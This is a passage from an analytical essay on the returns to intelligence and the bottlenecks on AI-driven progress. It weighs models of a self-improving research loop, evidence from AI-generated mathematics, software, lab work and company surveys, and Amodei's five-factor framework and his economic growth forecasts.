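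| 3 times (their choice) | 15% |
| 3.5 times (all stages of training) | 13% |
| 10 times (all stages of training) | 7% |

With the last estimate, a 9% gain per point would be enough to reverse the conclusion. But research inputs may also have grown more than threefold, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding work had grown 100-fold in six months.

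Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is more skeptical. He estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas the figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply about 1.8 times. The size of the productivity gain could explain most of the difference between these estimates. Technical workers surveyed by METR, which evaluates AI systems, said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. If that was the true gain over the same 16 points, the loop would have to be roughly 4 to 7 times stronger.

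Naam also sees no sign of acceleration in the measured pace of progress, although companies keep spending exponentially more to maintain it. He suggests that better AI may be necessary just to keep the present pace, and staffing figures support him. OpenAI's workforce has grown about 2.3-fold a year, and a company of 5,000 people growing at that rate would have about 320,000 after five years. At some point AI has to do the work of the extra researchers, or progress slows. Naam accepts that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

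### Efficiency and capability

Measuring AI progress with a single number treats quantity and quality as interchangeable. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He applies task-based models of economic growth to AI research. In his version, AI can improve in capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do at all, and in efficiency, which is how much of that work each chip does.

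Neither kind of progress is enough by itself. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster while the tasks left to people hold everything up. If only capability improves, a fixed number of AI workers spreads ever more thinly over more tasks. An explosion needs both of these ratios to exceed 1:

Efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research inputs

Capability returns = rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks / [(1 − σ) × growth of research inputs]

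Tadepalli sets σ, the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, at 0.61. He estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research inputs about 2.4-fold, which gives efficiency returns of 1.07.

Nobody has a list of all the tasks in AI research, so Tadepalli estimates the human share indirectly. METR measures the length of task that AI systems complete half the time, and since 2023 this length has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli combined this trend with the time that skilled people need for each of METR's 96 test tasks. By his calculation, each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that people still do. He then counts only the 46% of the trend that comes from better software, because he is asking what would happen with a fixed stock of chips. The result is a capability return of 3.45.

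Both returns exceed 1, but the uncertainty is large. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random 200,000 times from the ranges in published studies, both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He warns against treating this figure as the probability of an explosion. A more robust result is that efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the draws. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together.

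Earlier estimates of r for software fall on both sides of 1. Tadepalli's list runs from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson put r between 1 and 4 and argued that software progress probably outpaces the growth in research effort that it requires.

All these figures combine the effects of duplicated effort and of ideas getting harder to find, because only the ratio of the two can be estimated from past data. The distinction could matter once AI does the research. AI copies that share everything they learn might duplicate less effort than rival human teams, which would raise r above its historical value, but r would fall if the copies all had the same ideas.

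Tadepalli acknowledges that his model also leaves out compute for experiments and training, so his 49% figure doesn't account for the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu were trying to measure. The model also assumes that AI research tasks have the same distribution of lengths as METR's tasks. If research includes more projects that take months or years, people would keep a larger share of the work for longer.

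Tadepalli is less pessimistic than Cunningham and colleagues, but their results are compatible. Both get a value of about 1 for r. Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the loop is today, when AI does only part of the research, while Tadepalli asks where current trends would lead. The loop could therefore be too weak now and become strong enough later.

### The companies' own figures

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company sorted the work into 378 task categories, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and used its own models to help with the ratings. It also reported no sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress.

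These two findings are consistent. If the work that Claude leads took no human time and everything else went on as before, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to 1.35 times. This calculation leaves out any help Claude gives with the other 74%, which could be large, but it shows how a company can automate a quarter of its research without moving much faster.

The figures also allow a rough check on Tadepalli's estimate. The share of work that Claude does not lead fell from about 99% to 74% in six months. Using that rate in his formula instead of the trend in task length gives a capability return of about 0.8 rather than 3.45. Two readings six months apart are weak evidence, and leading work is a stricter standard than being able to do it. Still, capability may not be as safely above the threshold as it appears from METR's tasks.

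The same month, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

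None of these figures measures how much more research a company gets done when its model improves by one point, which is what Cunningham and colleagues need to know. They suggest giving teams random amounts of labor and compute and comparing the results. A cheaper method would be to ask research managers how much faster their work would go with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. The answers would also help settle whether compute and researchers are substitutes.

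### What faster AI progress would change outside

Amodei's footnote is about how an explosion in AI research would affect everything else, so the explosion would not by itself refute it. In the earlier example of a ten-year project with seven years of waiting for experiments, scientists who think a million times faster finish less than two weeks sooner than scientists who think a hundred times faster. If self-improvement only produced more and faster copies of powerful AI, it would barely speed up a project like this one.

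Self-improvement might also produce AI that is better at choosing experiments or inventing instruments. If a smarter system needed only three years of experiments instead of seven, the same project would take about three years. In his footnote, Amodei assumes without giving a reason that such gains stop soon after AI passes the level of a Nobel Prize winner.

Cunningham and colleagues offer him some support. They think the first self-sustaining acceleration would more likely be confined to work that a computer can check quickly, such as software, mathematics and games. Some AI research is of this kind, because an engineer can see within hours whether a program runs faster. A computer can't quickly check how a drug affects patients, so an AI could become far better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at predicting what a molecule will do in a patient.

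Compute can also grow in practice, although the models hold it fixed. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips, and AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled every year. This slower loop depends on factories and power plants, so Amodei's first factor limits it, but it can keep AI improving quickly even if the software loop is too weak to sustain itself. Amodei's forecast for biology does not depend on either loop after powerful AI arrives. He assumes a country of geniuses at the start of the decade, and they could make all the progress he predicts without getting any smarter.

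## What has been measured about returns to intelligence

People have used the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 on enough kinds of work to show where extra thinking helped and what else limited progress, though these systems were not a "country of geniuses". Mathematics is the simplest case because a proof needs no cells, patients or permits.

### Mathematics

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 math manuscripts by an unreleased model, sorted into 372 groups of results. It gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, and most results took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate that each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the whole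 run cost about $1,000 to $11,000 per group of results, at most a few months' pay for a mathematician.

An earlier AI disproof of the Jacobian conjecture left open whether the model had reasoned better than people or had only tried more candidates. In OpenAI's October release, only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples. Most of the others are general proofs, which nobody can find by testing cases one at a time. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports, citing Scientific American, that a single agent answering a single prompt produced nearly all the results. Both facts suggest that the results came from better reasoning.

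The success rate is harder to interpret. The model solved or advanced about 9% of its problems, compared with 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. OpenAI has not published the thousands of problems on which the model failed, and the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland wants it to publish them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Other mathematicians found some of the questions so specialized that they suspect the model posed them. A model that chooses its own questions can choose ones it is able to solve, so its success rate would be weak evidence about mathematics in general.

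One result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. According to the Riemann hypothesis, all the relevant zeros have a real part of ½. The model's 199-page proof rules out zeros with a real part above ⅞, while mathematicians had previously excluded only a thin, narrowing region. OpenAI says that the proof did not come from its standard procedure, so it probably took far more than three hours of computing. Leech and colleagues call the result unprecedented if true, but they see no practical use for it, because the algorithms it would improve already have fast versions that use randomness.

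Another result could matter more for Amodei's third factor, intrinsic complexity. The Exponential Time Hypothesis holds that the time to solve certain logic puzzles must grow exponentially with their size. In late October OpenAI announced a method that it says refutes the hypothesis. If the method is correct, computer scientists had mistaken the lack of a better algorithm for a limit on all algorithms. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* notes that nothing changes in practice yet, because the new method can still take an enormous amount of time. Experts, including two of the hypothesis's originators, are examining the method and have stressed that their involvement does not certify the result.

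### Checking proofs and understanding them

In *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the correctness of research-level proofs is "hard to establish without expert review". Refereeing the 722 manuscripts would take one expert 28 years at two weeks each. The 372 results took the equivalent of 47 days of computing at three hours each.

The results need some checking, partly because an error in one can affect others. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one that also affected the other two, and it revised 14 more. The release also includes a claimed proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. That proof relies on two other new results from the release, which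 nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote.

Mathematicians can have a computer do much of the checking by writing a proof in Lean, a programming language in which software verifies every step. Leech and colleagues count complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports about a third. Someone still has to confirm that the theorem stated in Lean is the intended one, and by October 10 nobody had done this for the release.

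A Lean proof also does not guarantee that the written argument is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT an incorrect proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). Asked to translate it into Lean, ChatGPT returned a valid proof with the correct factors. The researchers found similar mismatches in OpenAI's best-known result, its September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion. OpenAI's paper says that four extra derivatives are enough for one bound, but the Lean version uses five. The researchers do not claim that the paper is wrong, only that the Lean check does not show that it is right. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the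 problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

Computers are taking over the work of checking mathematical proofs. In September Anthropic used many AI agents to write a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and by November it could do so in 30 hours, about nine times faster. The start-up Axiom Math formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of tens of thousands of pages that no one had fully understood. Axiom says it found 96 errors, all minor, in 47 published papers. On November 10 a formal check settled a proof about prime numbers that Harald Helfgott first claimed in 2013. Checking proofs is mostly thinking, so more intelligence can help do it.

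Getting people to understand the results is harder. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not follow the manuscript on one of his favorite problems. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop that he would probably have deleted if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten in Chile, however, found that the ones he read cited other people's work better. OpenAI also says its model has proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, is mathematically sound. A committee of five physicists is withholding the 1,147-page proof until they are convinced it is correct.

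Whether this slows mathematics depends on who uses the results. If the aim is for mathematicians to understand more, that also takes their attention, which is scarce, so a thousand more manuscripts would add little. But AI systems can build on theorems that no person has read. Four other papers in the October release already cite the zeta function result.

### Software

Software also needs little besides thought, but it has to satisfy users, and several people usually handle it before it reaches them. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They combined the developers' public activity with Microsoft's records of who used AI tools, and matched each new AI user with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week a year earlier. This avoids comparing AI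 users with people who might also have been using AI privately.

The study covered three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types; agents that edit code alongside the developer; and agents that work alone until a task is finished. The table shows output after a developer adopts all three, as a multiple of output without them.

| Stage | Output with all three tools |
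|---|---|
| Lines of code written | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases to users | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at every stage. Demirer and colleagues explain this by modeling each stage as a CES function that combines the previous stage's output with new human effort. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between the two is 0.25. By the ceiling formula, if the previous stage's output made up half the cost of a stage, an unlimited supply of it would raise that stage's output by only 26%.

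This estimate is more relevant to Amodei's argument than economists' estimates from factories and occupations, because it compares AI's output directly with the effort that has to follow it. But that effort is also mostly thinking, such as reading code and deciding what to release. The low σ therefore shows that these AI tools were a poor substitute for human judgment, and a more capable system could take over some of it. The gain in releases grew from 10% with autocomplete to 30% with all three tools.

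The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025 in four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, though barely in one of them. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase, and a larger share of them failed to reach even a modest audience. Demirer and colleagues could not tell whether this was because the extra apps were poor or because people have limited time to find and try new ones.

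Developers chose when to adopt the tools, so the matching may have missed differences between them. The tools may also speed up releases only after a delay, since a project takes longer to finish than a commit. The data leave out most software that companies write for their own use or sell to other businesses.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied one such company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told several hundred engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year, using AI tools with no spending limit. The study covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. It compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

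Pull requests per developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21 a month to 44. After removing changes that affected the whole company, He and colleagues estimated that AI accounted for a 1.46-fold increase. Two methods that compare new users only with people who had not yet started gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used the tools and kept growing for months afterwards. This may explain why the results of shorter studies range from a 56% speed-up on isolated tasks to a 19% slowdown among experienced open-source developers.

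Monthly spending per developer on one of the tools, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose to about 1.7 times their earlier number. Spending per pull request therefore rose more than tenfold, a steep fall in average returns. Even so, each additional pull request cost roughly $45 in extra spending, which is cheap compared with an engineer's time.

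The scarce complement was code review, in which a colleague reads a change before it goes into the product. The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The company responded mostly by having AI review the changes. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from 19% to 84%. The share that reviewers commented on also fell, from 39% to 21%.

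Quality did not visibly decline, as developers reversed no larger a share of their changes than before. The changes also became bigger, so people did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But these measures would miss hidden defects and code that becomes harder to maintain. A similar pattern appears in open-source projects, where *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI received no outside review or comment. A company can remove a bottleneck by skipping a step such as review, but it finds out only later whether the step mattered.

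The average gain was also smaller in older code, at 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. The newer repositories also use more modern programming languages, so age may not be the cause. He and colleagues regard the whole case as close to the best a company could expect.

### Work at the laboratory bench

Following an AI's advice in a laboratory also takes manual skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. They worked alone in an equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on basic tasks, such as measuring liquids accurately, growing human cells and assembling pieces of DNA. All of them could search the internet, and 77 could also use the leading mid-2025 AI models from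 Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

Only 5.2% of the people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it, a difference well within chance. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 69% succeeded with it and 55% without it, though this gap narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with AI also succeeded about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks gave an estimated 1.4-fold improvement, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

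Some of these results fit the idea that practical skill is a scarce complement. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because people learn to handle cells by watching someone do it. But the trial does not show whether people failed because they lacked skill or because they got poor advice. The models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and chemicals, and novices may not have known which answers to doubt. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

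The trial is therefore weak evidence about powerful AI, which would give better advice and could direct trained technicians or robots. It does show that, in 2025, a model's high scores on biology tests did not reliably lead to results in the lab.

### Company profits

Company profits depend on every complement to AI at once, including staff, customers and the way work is organized. In its August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, the consulting firm McKinsey found that a larger share of big firms were scaling up their use of AI agents than a year earlier, but the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit had hardly changed.

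Missing complements could explain this, but so could the productivity J-curve, in which firms pay for reorganization first and benefit later. Competition could also hide gains. If every firm in an industry writes software more cheaply, prices may fall and customers receive the benefit. The survey question is also crude, because a firm whose profits rose 1% from AI last year and 10% this year is counted the same way both years. The survey shows that using more AI does not quickly lead more firms to profit from it, but it does not measure how much the firms that already profit are gaining.

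### Differences between people

Differences between people also provide evidence about returns to intelligence. In 2023 the sociologists Marc Keuschnigg, Arnout van de Rijt and Thijs Bol compared the pay of about 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on the cognitive test they took as military conscripts. Average scores rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean, an IQ of roughly 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay.

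This pattern could arise even if extra ability kept raising income. Suppose that 100 men out of 10,000 reach top incomes by inheriting a company or making a lucky investment, whatever their ability, and that 100 others reach the same incomes through ability two standard deviations above the mean. The 200 top earners would average only one standard deviation above the mean, yet an extra point of ability could be worth just as much as before to everyone who was not lucky. The Swedish study shows how able high earners are, whereas Amodei's question is what more able people achieve. The pattern may also differ between countries. Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Marko Terviö later reported that in Finland and Norway ability rises more steeply with earnings at the top.

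The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began in the United States in 1971, addresses Amodei's question more directly. It gave children of about 12 and 13 the mathematics part of the SAT, a test for university applicants, and David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and colleagues followed thousands of them for decades. They compared children who were all in the top 1% for their age, equivalent to an IQ of about 135 or higher. As adults, those in the top quarter of this group were several times as likely as those in the bottom quarter to publish scientific research or obtain a patent. Differences remained among people with the same level of degree, so better access to education does not fully explain them.

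Within the human range, returns to mathematical ability seem to continue well above the level where the Swedish curve flattened. This supports Amodei's view that talent matters for discovery, but there are several reasons not to extend the finding to AI.

Patents and publications reward whoever is first. If two laboratories are close to the same invention, the more able inventor gets the patent, but the world has the invention only a few months earlier than it otherwise would. As with the simultaneous discoveries that Merton described, the inventor's advantage can be much larger than the benefit to science.

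Gifted people are also rare. One more brilliant biologist can join a laboratory that already has equipment, staff and money, but a million more would have to share the existing laboratories' resources. Studies of people measure the value of extra talent while it is scarce, whereas powerful AI would make it plentiful.

These two reasons suggest that human data overstate the return to powerful AI. The data could also understate it, because everyone in these studies thinks at roughly human speed and can work on only one thing at a time. The data also cannot show the value of solving a problem that no person can solve. People could learn how far chess programs would surpass grandmasters only by building the programs, not by studying grandmasters.

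## Whether the five factors form one framework

Amodei introduces his list as factors "that limit or are complementary to intelligence", but limiting and complementing are different relations. A complement is an input that somebody can supply more of, like planes in an air force, while a limit can be anything that holds up the work. The idea of a marginal return comes from the theory of inputs, and only the first two items on his list behave like inputs.

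| Factor | What it is | What would loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | A scarce input, experiment time | Running more experiments at once, or finding faster ones |
| Need for data | A stock that experiments add to | More experiments or better instruments |
| Intrinsic complexity | A property of the task | Nothing, though a project can aim at an easier task |
| Constraints from humans | Rules and choices | A decision by whoever made the rule or has the choice |
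| Physical laws | Bounds on what is possible | Nothing |

Suppose a laboratory can run 100 experiments a month, of which 25 give a clear result. Better planning might raise the number of clear results to 50, as much as doubling the equipment would. This gain is a marginal return to intelligence in the ordinary sense, and the laboratory can compare it with the return to buying more machines.

The other three factors, complexity, rules and physical law, don't allow such a comparison because a laboratory can't buy changes in them. If an ethics committee permits only 20 of the 100 experiments, for example, the laboratory cannot buy permission for a 21st. In a production function, experiment time and data are inputs alongside intelligence. Complexity affects the function's shape, rules determine which mixtures of inputs are legal, and physical law makes some functions impossible. An economist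 could measure σ between thinking and experiments and still not know how long a rule will last.

### How the factors are related

Amodei writes that in biology the speed of the physical world, the shortage of data and intrinsic complexity are all related, and he partly blames complexity for the poor quality of the data. He gives no formula, but a simple one connects the three for a project that learns through successive rounds of experiments:

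Time needed = (information needed / information per round) × time per round

Complexity raises the information needed, poor data lowers the information per round, and the speed of the outside world sets the time per round. If a project needs 24 units of information and gets two from each three-month round, it takes 12 rounds, or three years. An AI that halved the information needed, by making better use of what biologists already know, and doubled the information from each round would cut this to three rounds, or nine months. The two gains multiply, so the project goes four times as fast. But it would still take at least three months unless the AI also shortened the rounds.

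The formula is a simplification, since nobody can count the units of information needed to cure a disease. But it fits Amodei's remark that researchers must repeat experiments an "irreducible" number of times to learn what they cannot deduce. It can also include the last two factors, because rules determine which rounds a laboratory may run and physical law limits how short a round can be.

Because the factors are related, nobody can divide a delay neatly among them. An osteoporosis trial takes years because fractures are rare, drugs affect bone slowly, and the regulator wants evidence about fractures. Removing the regulator's requirement might save no time, since a careful company would still want the evidence.

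The list also leaves out equipment, money and raw materials, even though Amodei's own analogy starts with planes, which are equipment. He mentions a bigger particle accelerator only as a source of data. Yet equipment is the scarce input in Kording and Marinescu's model, and it was the main cost of the Manhattan Project. Amodei himself treated equipment as a limit in his February 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. When he explained why Anthropic had not ordered $10 trillion of computing power for 2027, he first said that nobody could produce that much.

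In the same interview he gave another reason for diminishing returns that is not on the list. He said AI models can keep getting smarter, but their extra value may shrink once they have solved human biology, because the harder mathematical problems that remain will matter less. This reason does not involve bottlenecks, since it would apply even with unlimited laboratories and perfect rules. His claim about what matters is disputable because he had also mentioned robotics and missions to Mars.

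### A checklist or a prediction

Readers can treat the framework as a checklist for finding where more thinking would help or, more strongly, as a prediction that returns to intelligence will fall and that other factors will cap the pace of progress.

A checklist can't be false, but it would be useless if informed people who applied it to the same project kept reaching different answers, or if it ranked fields no better than chance. Mathematics, which needs no experiments or permits, has seen some of the clearest gains from AI, as one would expect from the list. Software should show similar gains, but AI tools have increased the amount of code far more than the number of releases. A defender of the list could explain this by counting code review under the speed of the outside world, since reviewers work at their own pace. But if the factors are read that broadly, almost any delay can be matched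 to one of them afterwards, so the list gives little help in predicting which delay will matter.

Amodei applies something like the checklist to his own company. He told Patel that coding models sped up work there by perhaps 15 to 20% overall, up from about 5% six months before. He cited Amdahl's law as the reason to remove the remaining obstacles. By that law, a company that made a sixth of its work instant would speed up by 20% overall.

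The strong reading is hard to test because the outcomes Amodei expects or thinks possible in biology range from 50 years of progress in ten, a fivefold speed-up, to 1,000 years in five, a 200-fold one. He comes closest to ruling out an outcome when he doubts 100 years of progress in one. The clearest evidence against a cap would be a laboratory that kept the same equipment and doubled its speed with each of several new AI systems. A decade in which powerful AI existed and biology sped up by less than 50% would suggest that his estimate is too high.

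Amodei's view that constraints loosen over time makes testing even harder, because both slow early years and fast progress afterwards are consistent with it. A test would need dates set in advance, such as the year by which companies will no longer need most animal studies, but he does not give one for each constraint.

The interactive simulator *Marginal Returns to Intelligence* shows how easily one reading turns into the other. Users can raise intelligence from 1 to 100 times its present level and see some fields speed up while others "hit walls". The simulation requires numbers for each bottleneck, which Amodei's essay doesn't supply.

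The forum post *Why do People Think Intelligence Will be “Easy”?*, which does not discuss Amodei, makes the stronger prediction that the marginal returns to investing in better minds will diminish faster than linearly around and just beyond the human level. Investment can be measured in units such as dollars or computing power, but intelligence has no agreed scale, and no one can check the prediction without one.

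Amodei's cap may also be partly a preference. In a footnote to the 2024 essay, he writes that the pace he describes is probably "close to the limits of what society can absorb" without extreme turbulence. If an aligned AI or its owners slowed down to avoid that turbulence, progress would level off without reaching a physical limit, and someone who measured only the pace could not tell which had caused it.

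### What the growth models add and leave out

The growth models are narrower than Amodei's framework but more exact. The table compares them on the points that a forecast needs.

| Model | Unit of intelligence | Substitution | Time horizon | Level or growth rate | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | None, though he measures progress in years of human research | Not stated; varies by task and over time | 5 to 10 years after powerful AI | A faster rate of discovery | None; he calls it a guess |
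| Aghion and colleagues | Share of tasks that machines do | σ below 1 between tasks | Long run | Growth rate | Mostly theory |
| Kording and Marinescu | Computing power, adjusted for better algorithms | σ of 0.6 between intelligence and physical work | Years during and after automation | Mainly the level | Some values borrowed, others illustrative |
| Jones and Tonetti | Share of tasks that machines do, and how fast machines improve | σ of 0.3 between tasks | 1950 to 2060 and beyond | Both | US business data, with an AI's estimates of task shares |
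| Erdil and Besiroglu | Computing power equal to a human brain | Differs between their arguments | This century | Growth rate | Partly, from hardware prices and estimates about the brain |
| Restrepo | Computing power that replaces a unit of labor | Perfect within each kind of work | Long run | Both | None |

The models also include people as workers whom machines can help or replace, while Amodei's list includes them as a source of rules and delays. *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, by the economist Robin Hanson, separates the two effects on workers. Machines help workers when the machines get better at jobs they already do, and replace workers when they take over new jobs. Hanson expects wages to rise at first, while computers do only a few jobs, and possibly to fall later as fast as computer prices do. Amodei's five factors provide no way to work out when wages would start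 to fall.

However, none of the models in the table includes experiments that take a fixed time, rules that someone could repeal, or a stock of data. They represent better instruments only as a general rise in productivity. Someone using them could not explain why making 1,000 years of progress in biology in ten years might be easier than making 100 years of progress in one.

Amodei also leaves the last part of the comparison open. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes inventions that raise the level of output from those that keep it growing faster. The light bulb made workers permanently more productive, but the extra growth ended once nearly everyone had one. The electric dynamo, which led to many further inventions, and the microscope, which improved research itself, had longer-lasting effects on growth. Amodei's AI biologist sounds like the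 microscope. But if it mainly makes discoveries that are already within reach, its effect could be more like the light bulb's, with biology ending the decade 90 years ahead and then returning to its old pace. Amodei's forecast doesn't extend far enough to show which would happen.

### Growth of 10 to 20% a year

Amodei's claims about the economy have become bolder since 2024. In his essay that year, he was hopeful but not confident about unprecedented growth, and he mentioned 20% a year only as a dream scenario for developing countries. Ojha's *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI* reports that Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, treats sustained growth of 10 to 20% a year as plausible. A month later, Amodei gave Patel the same range for the economy in general and attributed it to the 2024 essay. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* reports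 a slightly lower range from him, 10 to 15%.

The table sets these figures beside others. The two from Charles Jones's scenarios are for income per person in 2040.

| Forecast or scenario | Annual growth | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, automation as since 1950 | 2.3% | 30 years |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | About 7%, if the gain builds up over four years | 10 years |
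| Amodei | 10 to 20% | 4 to 7 years |
| Jones, every industry improves like computers | 13% | 6 years |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher | 30% and beyond | Under 3 years |
| Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic | 100% | 1 year |

In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, GDP is 32% higher by 2030. They compare this with mainstream estimates that AI will add about 1.5 percentage points to annual labor productivity growth. RAND, a US research organization, simulated an economy in which AI replaces workers completely and one in which it only assists them. Annual growth was 3.8 points higher on average in the first, but 2.6 points higher in the median run, so a minority of very fast runs raised the average. RAND describes this difference as an upper bound. Adding the 3.8 points to ordinary growth of 2% gives about 6%, though an economy with assistive AI might already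 grow faster than 2%.

Amodei's range is hard to reconcile with his own framework, which implies that the economy should speed up much less than biology. If output normally grows by 2% a year, growth of 10% fits nearly five years of ordinary progress into each year, and growth of 20% fits about nine. This is close to the speed-up he predicts for biology. But he argues in the 2024 essay that technology has obviously high returns to intelligence, while the economy involves many human constraints and a lot of intrinsic complexity. He doubts, for example, that an AI could solve the socialist calculation problem, the problem of planning how to allocate a whole economy's resources without market prices.

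He also told Patel that once AI models build their successors and everything else, "the whole economy will kind of go at the same pace". That contradicts both the essay's idea that the effect varies by task and field and Baumol's analysis, in which sectors that improve slowly take a growing share of spending.

After ten years at 10% growth, the bottom of his range, the economy would be 2.1 times as large as at 2% growth. At 20%, the top of the range, it would be five times as large. In Jones and Tonetti's calculation, unlimited free cognitive work raises output by 50% at σ = 0.5. If all the displaced workers and equipment also moved to the remaining tasks, output would rise to 2.25 times its starting value, just enough for the bottom of the range. Reaching the top would require something more, such as robots that do much of the physical work or discoveries on the scale he expects in biology.

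Amodei's prediction for the AI industry could come true much more easily. He finds it hard to imagine that AI companies will not earn trillions of dollars in revenue before 2030. World output is about $120 trillion a year, so even $3 trillion of new output would add only 2.5%, or less than one percentage point of growth a year over four years. Faster growth would have to come from what customers do with AI.

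He rejected growth of 300% a year, although the computing power that AI companies build is roughly tripling each year. He argues that the economy can spend only so much on computing, and his rough figures support this. He expects the industry to build 300 gigawatts in 2029, each costing $10 billion to $15 billion a year, or $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion in total. After three more triplings, the annual cost would be $80 trillion to $120 trillion, roughly all of today's world output. This is a good argument against 300%, but it relies on money and equipment, which his list of five factors leaves out.

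An average could also hide large differences between places. Amodei worries that growth could reach 50% in Silicon Valley and the places connected to it while staying near its present pace elsewhere. If the rest of a country grew at 2.5%, about 16% of its economy would have to grow at 50% for the average to reach 10%. The San Francisco Bay Area produces about 4% of US output, so if it alone grew at 50%, national growth would at first be between 4 and 5%.

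### How fast AI spreads

Amodei's account of the delay after powerful AI arrives is closer to his framework. He expects AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology, "but not infinitely fast". He told Patel that trillions of dollars in revenue could take one or two years to arrive, or conceivably five, though he doubted it would be that long. Robotics might take another year or two. His evidence is partly Anthropic's own revenue, which grew about tenfold a year, from almost nothing to $9–10 billion in 2025. He also said that a large company adopts a coding tool months later than a start-up because lawyers and security staff have to approve it, executives have to justify the cost, and somebody has to set it up for thousands of developers.

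Patel thinks people use slow adoption as an excuse for what the models cannot do. Companies hire people all the time and pay about $50 trillion a year in wages, even though a new employee takes months to become useful and may turn out badly. An AI can read a company's messages and files in minutes, and once a company finds one that works well, it can use as many copies as it wants. If AI could do the work, Patel argues, it should be easier to bring in than a person.

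This is a strong objection to blaming every disappointment on slow adoption. But hiring is easy partly because companies have spent a long time building contracts, training and supervision for human employees. They are still building the equivalents for AI, which are intangible investments of the kind Amodei mentioned in 2024. Studying a company that used AI only where those equivalents already existed would show how much of the delay comes from the organization and how much from the model.

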